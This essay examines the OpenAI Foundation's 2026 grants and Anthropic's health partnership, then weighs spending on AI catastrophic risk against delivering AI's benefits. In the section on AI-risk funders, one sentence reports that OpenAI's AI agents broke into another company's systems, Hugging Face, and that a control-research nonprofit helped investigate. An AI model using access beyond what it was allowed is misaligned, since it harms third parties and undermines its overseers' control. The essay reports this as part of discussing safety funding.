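The foundation's main announcements between April and October 2026 add up to about $765 million.

| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Alzheimer's | Over $100 million | Medical research |
| Public Data for Health | Over $125 million | Open scientific datasets |
| Hepatitis C care | $100 million | Getting an existing cure to patients |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 grants | $59.5 million | American nonprofits |
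| Economic Futures | $250 million | Jobs and economic security |
| AI Resilience | Over $130 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people |

The first four programmes, about half of the total, are for delivering benefits. AI Resilience makes up 17%. The rest is the $250 million that Siddarth and Zaremba announced in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* for "secure and abundant economic futures". That money is meant partly to spread AI's gains and partly to protect people from its effects on work.

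Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* treats the economic programme as part of the resilience agenda. Counting it that way would make the split roughly even, but unemployment is not the kind of severe harm that mainly concerns safety-minded organizations. Even the $130 million includes research on how chatbots affect children. Zaremba did not say how the sum was divided among the four subjects, but the amount for preventing engineered pandemics or keeping control of advanced AI was probably well under that.

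These shares are provisional. The $130 million figure dates from June, when the foundation was still finalizing the grants and promised more. The announced amounts also total about $235 million less than the $1 billion the foundation has approved. If that $235 million all went to resilience, its share would rise from 17% to about 37%.

### Alzheimer's disease and its paying market

Alzheimer's disease is an odd choice for a charity that wants to fill gaps left by the market. Rich countries have millions of patients, most with public or private insurance, so an effective drug would earn a fortune. Companies have responded to this incentive. Trefethen, who left Coefficient Giving in 2026 to run the foundation's science programme, reports in *AI for Alzheimer's* that more than 100 drugs have entered clinical trials since 2000 and that almost all of them failed to work or had unwanted side effects.

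The failures suggest that science is a bigger obstacle than revenue, but companies still neglect some of the scientific work. The foundation is paying the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit, to study how genetic and environmental risks combine in lab-grown brain tissue. This is close to the basic research that Nelson and Arrow expected firms to underfund.

Other grants support the search for biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease in blood or elsewhere. Alzheimer's develops over decades, so prevention trials would be much shorter if a biomarker could reliably show early on that a treatment was working. Budish and colleagues found that companies avoid this kind of slow project in cancer.

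The foundation will also support tests of treatments that no company can profitably patent. The shingles vaccine and lithium orotate, a cheap lithium salt, have shown some promise against dementia, though the main evidence for lithium comes from mice. A company that paid for a successful trial would have to share the sales with every other manufacturer.

Grants for designing new drugs with AI are harder to justify on these grounds. Investors already fund companies that do this, and a successful Alzheimer's drug would be very profitable for them. A grant could still make such a drug available sooner, but the foundation can claim credit only for the time saved.

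### Open data and an unused cure

Public health data has a stronger claim to charitable money, because a company that publishes a dataset also helps its rivals. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) justify the programme on the grounds that no single institution may have enough incentive to pay for data that would be very valuable to everyone.

One grant goes to OpenADMET, which will measure how drug-like molecules enter and move through the body, then hold open contests to predict the results. About 90% of drug candidates fail in human trials, often for reasons related to this movement. Better predictions would help most with drugs that are barely worth developing.

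Another project, CTD Commons, will try to acquire the regulatory files of failed or shelved drugs and publish them. The files cover animal tests, manufacturing and letters from the FDA, very little of which reaches scientific journals. ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) reports that the University of North Carolina will receive $40 million to collect data from hundreds of tumours for designing personalized cancer vaccines. The huge market for cancer drugs doesn't give any one company a reason to publish its data.

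The hepatitis C grant is meant to improve access to treatment. A cure has existed for more than a decade, yet two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated, according to Makanju in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*. The money will help health workers use AI to search records, find patients who have dropped out of care and follow them through treatment. This could work well where health workers have lost track of patients, but it won't get insurers to pay for the drugs.

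So far the foundation has favoured the United States. All the People-First grants go to American organizations, and the hepatitis C programme starts in four American states. Taylor's March plan also included work on deadly diseases that receive too little research money, starting with a workshop, but the first two science programmes were on Alzheimer's and public data. Open data may eventually help patients anywhere, but for now the foundation has put much less emphasis than the Anthropic partnership on people too poor to be a profitable market.

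### Results so far

Neither organization has published good evidence that its grants improved people's health or incomes. Anthropic says many effects will take time and promises to report candidly what it learns. The study of Penda's clinics remains the best published test of a health tool that an AI company helped build, but it did not establish whether patients recovered better.

The OpenAI Foundation has published encouraging stories from its grantees. *Supporting Communities* (2026), for example, credits a North Carolina nonprofit that uses AI for paperwork with helping schools triple the number of students who receive mental health services. Without similar schools for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the increase was due to AI. The nonprofit had also already done the work described by the time the foundation announced its grant.

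The hepatitis C programme should be easier to judge. Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation* reports a target of at least doubling cure rates over two years. Cure rates might also rise because of cheaper drugs or new state policies, so evaluators would need to compare the chosen states with others.

### Credits, customers and reputation

Usage credits make a company's generosity hard to measure. Suppose a company gives a health ministry credits with a list price of $10 million. The company gives up roughly $4 million if that is what running the models costs. If the ministry would have paid only $2 million for the service, it would rather have had $3 million in cash. It also can't use credits to pay nurses or buy bed nets. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it values credits, or how much of the $200 million they make up.

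Free access may also bring in customers. A teacher who learns to plan lessons with Claude may later want her school to pay for it. AI companies similarly hope that free subscriptions in India will lead to sales. If a company would have made the same offer purely to win customers, the offer is part of the default outcome, however useful it is.

Both organizations partly address this concern. Anthropic says it will release many of its tools and datasets for use with any company's models. The OpenAI Foundation calls its People-First grants "product-agnostic", meaning the nonprofits can choose any company's AI or none. The grants are also unrestricted cash, which avoids having to value credits. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the first round of these grants, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 groups.

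Giving can also improve the reputation of a company under criticism. Fortune (2026) noted that the $1 billion plan came amid complaints about data centres' effect on electricity bills and lawsuits accusing chatbots of worsening mental health crises. Elizabeth Kelly, who runs Anthropic's team, told Reuters that the Gates partnership was "core to who we are as a company". Mixed motives need not reduce the benefit. Merck surely gained goodwill by donating ivermectin, but this did not make the tablets less effective. However, a donor that cares about its image at home may prefer to fund work on Alzheimer's rather than sleeping sickness.

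The foundation's critics worry more about who controls it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, found that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, is one of the two who serve only the foundation. The foundation says it is a separate nonprofit that operates independently. The overlap between the boards probably matters little for grants to cancer researchers, but it could matter a great deal for safety grants, because the same directors might have to fund research that would delay one of OpenAI's products.

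### Funders that concentrate on AI risk

Charitable budgets for AI risk have been small next to these sums. In February 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for technical safety research, planning to spend about $40 million over five months. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. That is slightly less than the OpenAI Foundation's $40 million for cancer vaccine data. OpenAI later called in Redwood to help investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

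Charitable grants are only part of the spending on AI risk, since AI companies also employ safety researchers and governments run testing institutes. Zaremba agrees that companies invest heavily in model safety but thinks society also needs independent institutions to check their work. The foundation could become one of the largest outside funders of model safety, depending on how much of its $130 million for resilience goes to it.

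Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public, and Anthropic did so in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Nobody knows what share of the money donors will give to risk reduction, but just 1% would be $400 million a year, 11 times Redwood's grant.

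Stan warns that this would make independent scrutiny of AI companies depend on those companies' share prices. The OpenAI Foundation's health grants depend on share prices too. Taylor said in 2025 that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more money its nonprofit will have to give away, according to Digital Health Insights. A crash in AI shares would therefore shrink the budgets for both benefits and safety, even if the need for both remained.

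## How to divide effort between reducing risk and delivering benefits

People who want to put scarce effort into AI's risks often conclude that the next dollar does more good against risk because companies will supply the benefits anyway. But either claim can be true without the other. Markets leave out many people whom a new technology could help, yet a dollar spent on reaching them might still do less good than a dollar spent on preventing a catastrophe. Or markets might supply nearly all of AI's benefits, and a donor might be able to supply the rest so cheaply that it does more good per dollar than any available safety project.

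### Markets undersupply safety too

Companies and governments have weak incentives to pay for protection that mostly helps other people. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gave several reasons in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. A company earns money from a more capable AI model, while a method that makes every model safer also helps its rivals. Each country can leave the others to pay for preventing a pandemic. Most of the people with something at stake are not yet born, so they can't vote or buy anything. Politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster.

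Suppose a safety test costs $50 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, of which only $20 million would fall on the company. The company won't run the test, although it is worth 20 times its cost. Drug companies neglect poor patients for a similar reason.

Charles Jones (not the Jones who modelled bottlenecks in research) estimates how much society should spend in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. He then multiplies three cautious guesses: how strongly the risk responds to spending (0.01), the size of the risk (1%) and the value of a remaining life in years of consumption (180). The result, 1.8%, is roughly the share of national income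 to spend each year. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to escape the risk, even using the estimates of Yann LeCun, one of the least worried AI experts. This figure measures what safety would be worth, not how much safety the money could buy.

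Both calculations compare spending on safety with ordinary consumption, but a donor has better alternatives. According to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, some health charities can save a child's life for about $3,000. American agencies value one life at $10 million, which would save more than 3,000 children at that price. Jones therefore gives governments a good reason to spend more on safety, but he doesn't give donors a reason to move money from bed nets to safety.

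Companies pay for some safety work for commercial reasons. If a company's AI agents leak customers' files or break into another firm's systems, the company can face lawsuits, lost sales and new regulation. Suppose a company would spend $10 million on research to prevent this. If a charity pays for the same research, the company saves $10 million and may spend it on making its models more capable. The charity has added little safety, just as a donor adds little by paying for a drug that a company would have developed anyway.

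Charitable money for risk reduction probably adds most where no company would pay for the work, such as ways to verify an international treaty, independent checks on companies' claims, and research on controlling systems far more capable than today's. Even where some companies would pay, charitable money rarely just replaces theirs, because public research also reaches companies that would not have paid for it. Some people in the field argue against fixing small failures, because doing so removes the warnings that prompt governments to act. This may sometimes happen, but leaving a failure unfixed for that reason is dangerous, because nobody can be sure that the next one will be small.

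### An invented comparison

An organization with $100 million might have to choose between two proposals. The first has a 30% chance of making a treatment available two years sooner. The treatment saves 100,000 lives a year, so the proposal would save 0.3 × 2 × 100,000, or 60,000, lives in expectation. The second would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, which would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Health charities that save a child's life for $3,000 could save about 33,000 children with the same money, if they could use that much without their costs rising.

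Risk reduction wins, but small changes reverse the result.

| Change to the guesses | Treatment | Risk reduction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 lives | 80,000 lives | Risk reduction |
| The treatment comes three years sooner instead of two | 90,000 lives | 80,000 lives | Treatment |
| Another funder would have achieved one of the two years | 30,000 lives | 80,000 lives | Risk reduction |
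| Half of the safety work replaces work a company would have done | 60,000 lives | 40,000 lives | Treatment |
| Years of life count instead of lives, with 60 years left for each patient and 40 for the average person | 3.6 million years | 3.2 million years | Treatment |
| 80 billion future people also count | 60,000 lives | 880,000 lives | Risk reduction |

The two proposals would be equal if the safety project cut the risk by 0.00075 percentage points instead of 0.001, a difference nobody can measure. Researchers can test a treatment in a trial and look up how long similar ones took to reach patients, but no experiment can show that the risk of catastrophe fell from 5% to 4.999%. One rough check is to scale the guess up. If $100 million cuts the risk by 0.001 points, $100 billion would cut it by one point, assuming that returns don't diminish. Anyone who finds that implausible has reason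 to change the guess.

Such uncertainty does not automatically favour the project that is easier to measure. If the guess of 0.001 is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the average of 0.0001 and 0.01 is about 0.005, which raises the expected number of lives saved to about 400,000. But a safety project can backfire, for instance by teaching companies how to build more capable systems, and a modest chance of that could cancel the whole gain.

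### The case for putting risk first

Adding future people changes the example far more than any other row in the table. Bostrom's (2003) most conservative estimate in *Astronomical Waste* is that humanity loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives for every second it delays settling the surrounding galaxies. Avoiding extinction still matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a decade loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

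The argument also holds without counting other galaxies. 80,000 Hours notes that one generation per century for 100 million years makes a million future generations. The charity ranks AI's risks among the world's most pressing problems. In *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, an article for the charity, Qureshi (2026) estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important of these risks. Qureshi also accepts that AI's benefits could be enormous. The case for reducing risk does not depend on those benefits arriving by default, because even a huge gain for people alive now is small compared with what is at stake for a million future generations.

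This argument depends on counting people who may never exist. It also assumes that if humanity survives this danger, it will survive the later ones. If every later century carried a 10% chance of extinction, surviving this one would add about ten more centuries on average, which is a lot but far fewer than a million.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, object that the argument implies people today should accept extreme sacrifices for a small reduction in risk, so no democratic government could follow it. They argue instead that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Like Jones's estimate, this conclusion is meant for governments deciding how much to spend, and a donor still has to compare safety with other good causes.

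Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view, on which an outcome matters only if it is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction would then shorten each living person's life by about 40 years, a harm he placed in the same range as that from poverty, hunger and disease. On this view he saw "no easy answer" about where to direct effort, because that would depend on where a particular person was best placed to contribute. He added that the answer changes if people now alive might live long enough to enjoy a vastly better future, because they would then have a strong interest in both safety and speed.

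### The case for faster progress

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Supporters of faster AI development argue that if AI could eventually prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay means losing tens of millions of lives. They can hold this view and still take the risk of extinction into account. Counting only people now alive, a one-year delay would be well worthwhile if it cut the risk by ten percentage points, because it would save 800 million expected lives and lose at most 62 million. A ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point would save 80 million and lose as many as 620 million, so it could do far more harm than good.

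These supporters distrust arguments about the next billion years because experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over the next 20. They also point out that an AI that replaced humanity might build its own civilization, so the universe would not be left empty as it would after an asteroid strike. But 8 billion people would still die, and the point supports their argument only if AI systems can have lives worth living, which nobody knows.

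One historical argument is that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. This is a good reason to release weaker systems and learn from them, but it applies poorly to a system whose first serious fault could kill everyone.

The case for speeding up AI in general, as Mechanize hopes to do by automating work, is strongest if the risk is low or if waiting would do little to reduce it. Most efforts to deliver benefits, such as a charity buying bed nets or publishing data on a neglected disease, need not make AI advance faster, so someone who rejects acceleration can still support them.

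### What a delay costs

More than 20 years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026) examined the choice for people now alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. People have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that such an AI, if it went well, would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

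The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety improves. Waiting a year exposes the average person to a 2.5% chance of dying before the benefits arrive. In his simplest model, the best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m is the present death rate and n is the death rate afterwards. If the result is negative, the best choice is not to wait. Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. With a starting risk of 5%, the model recommends going ahead at once. With 20% it recommends waiting about eight months, and with 50% about nine years. If safety work removes only 1% a year, the model recommends no delay even at 50%, because waiting achieves so little.

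More detailed versions usually favour a pause of months or a few years, after the system exists but before its full release, when researchers can test the system itself. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and lists many ways a badly designed pause could make matters worse, such as pushing the work into secret military programmes.

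The model leaves out future generations, and its averages don't show who gets the treatments. Someone who never receives them has 40 years left either way, so any added risk is a loss. If only half the world receives them, average life expectancy is 720 years and the acceptable risk is still 94%, although the other half would bear that risk with no benefit. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want AI sooner, because they have more to gain and less to lose. For the poor, this is true only if the treatments reach them, and the history of HIV drugs suggests that this could take years and a lot of public money.

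### Rowing, steering and sharing the work

In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky separates these positions by comparing the world to a ship. Rowing means speeding up science, technology and growth so the ship reaches its current destination sooner. Steering means looking ahead and choosing a better destination, and it includes most work on AI risk. Equity means making relations between the passengers fairer, and it includes medical research for people the market would underserve.

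By these definitions, Mechanize's work is rowing, and most of the benefit delivery that a safety-minded organization might fund is equity. Karnofsky thinks that rowing has improved most people's lives over the past two centuries, though he isn't sure why, and that equity has a very good record. Steering has an unimpressive record, and he could find hardly any examples of people who foresaw a particular development more than 10 or 20 years away and successfully changed its course. He favours steering anyway, because he thinks advanced AI is easier to see coming than most past changes were. Steering's record is a reason to expect many steering projects to fail, and to prefer those that deal with dangers that are already visible.

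Funding both risk reduction and the delivery of benefits makes sense when returns diminish. In the invented example, suppose a second $100 million for risk reduction would save only 50,000 expected lives, because the best projects already have funding. An organization with $200 million would then save 130,000 expected lives by spending it all on risk reduction, and 140,000 by dividing it equally. Diminishing returns matter much more to a foundation with billions than to someone giving $1,000, whose gift is too small to use up the best opportunities. A small donor who is confident that one cause is better has little reason to split the money.

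Moral uncertainty is another reason for a large funder to divide its budget. If its directors are unsure how much future people count, a split keeps the whole budget from depending on one answer. But the uncertainty doesn't determine how large each share should be, and an equal split is no more neutral than any other.

For people choosing a job, skills may matter more than either argument. A specialist in malaria trials who retrains to study neural networks could spend years becoming a mediocre safety researcher, while the trials lose someone good. Money moves between causes much more easily than skills do. Inside an AI company, how much a benefits team takes away from safety work depends on where its staff come from. Hiring an engineer who would otherwise be improving a sales tool takes nothing away from that work, but hiring one from the team that tests new models may set it back a lot.

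AI companies also have resources that outsiders lack. They can improve a model's Chichewa, lend engineers to a health ministry and test systems that nobody else can use yet. A foundation is better placed to buy medicines or pay for independent scrutiny. Two organizations with identical values may therefore be right to divide their effort very differently.

### Work that serves both aims

Some projects both reduce severe risks and help people in ordinary years. Health workers can regularly sequence all the genetic material in waste water and look for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. 80,000 Hours recommends this because it could reveal a new virus, including an engineered one, before doctors know what to look for. The same machines and staff can track cholera or polio in the meantime, which keeps the staff in practice and gives governments a reason to keep paying them.

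Vaccine technology can also both reduce risk and deliver benefits. A manufacturer can make an mRNA vaccine for a new disease by changing the genetic instructions and keeping most of the process the same. A factory that makes mRNA vaccines for poor countries in normal times could therefore switch to a new vaccine in a pandemic. Markets tend to provide too little of this spare capacity, for the same reason that hospitals pay too little for antibiotics they hope not to use.

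Serving two aims is valuable only if the total benefit is large. Suppose a $100 million surveillance network saves 30,000 people from ordinary outbreaks and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.0007 percentage points, worth another 56,000 expected lives. Its total of 86,000 is higher than that of either original proposal, although it achieves less on each aim than the proposal designed for that aim. A network that saved 15,000 people and cut the risk by 0.0003 percentage points would total only 39,000, less than either proposal.

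Leigh warns that better biological modelling helps people design pathogens as well as vaccines. In one experiment he cites, researchers altered the mousepox virus so that it killed every infected mouse and overcame vaccination. In another, researchers spent about six months and about $100,000 making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. Surveillance and protective equipment carry much less of this danger than research that makes viruses easier to design, so it is safer to start with them.

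### Public trust and the excuse for racing

A safety-minded organization may hope that useful work will make people more willing to listen to its warnings. Bostrom notes that people who call for a pause may lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows. Patients might trust them more after seeing them help deliver a medicine. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, so trust is better treated as a bonus from a project that is worth doing anyway. Extra trust in an AI company could even do harm if it made regulators less watchful.

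The larger danger is that people will use the benefits as an excuse for racing. Karnofsky finds it suspiciously convenient that the case for rowing so often favors whatever makes technology investors rich, though he thinks the case is good. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's timing paper and a recent one by Amodei. He reads both as arguments for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the surgery comparison loosely, as if the paper had shown that faster is better.

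The premise that markets deliver benefits by default is a good answer to this excuse. If several companies are a few months apart, one that takes three extra months to test a model will hardly delay the benefits, because a rival will soon sell something similar. Managers who believe that market forces make the benefits inevitable can't also claim that patients will die unless their company hurries. For the same reason, one company's caution can achieve only so much, since rivals may release something just as dangerous. But a leading company can use its head start for testing, and Bostrom considers this one of the less harmful kinds of pause because it ends when a competitor catches up.

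A company can guard against the excuse by keeping the two decisions separate. The people who judge whether a model is safe to release should not count another team's work with clinics in its favor.

### Four tests for a benefit project

An organization can apply four tests to a proposed benefit project. Suppose researchers want money to develop a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year for 20 years, so they claim the project would save 2 million lives.

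The organization should first ask who would pay if it did not. A company would probably supply the treatment to patients whose insurer or government would pay for it. If those patients make up a quarter of the total, the project can take credit for at most 75,000 lives a year. The organization should ask the same question about testing, manufacturing and delivery.

It should then find out who else would do the work. Another foundation may be considering the same grant, or a company may have already developed a similar product. If there is a one-in-three chance that someone else would act just as soon, the expected figure falls to 50,000 a year. Asking other funders directly takes little effort and can remove the need to guess what they would do.

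The next step is to estimate how much sooner the project would make the treatment available. Most inventions would eventually be made without any particular grant. If the others would have developed the treatment two years later, the project saves two years' worth of lives, or 100,000, instead of 20 years' worth. With a 30% chance of success, it would save 30,000 lives in expectation, or 1.5% of the number in the proposal. This may still be a very good use of money. If the project cost $90 million, it would match the best health charities, at $3,000 per life saved.

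The last test is whether the project raises the risk of a catastrophe. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, shows that much can depend on this risk. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science may also mean that terrorists can engineer a pandemic sooner. He finds that the benefits of science easily outweigh the expected deaths if such attacks could not end civilization.

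If extinction is possible, the right division of effort depends on whose forecast is right. In a large forecasting tournament, specialists' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as those of superforecasters, who have a good record on short-term questions. In one version of Clancy's model that uses the specialists' numbers, faster science is a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present human welfare. With the superforecasters' numbers, only someone who valued the future far more highly would want to slow science down.

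A single project is easier to judge than science as a whole, because reviewers can look at what it will publish and who could misuse it. If the proposed treatment required a public tool for redesigning viruses, and the tool raised the chance of a catastrophe by 0.0004 percentage points, the expected loss would be 32,000 lives, more than the 30,000 the treatment would save. Restricting the tool to approved laboratories might halve the added risk, and the project would then save 14,000 lives on balance.
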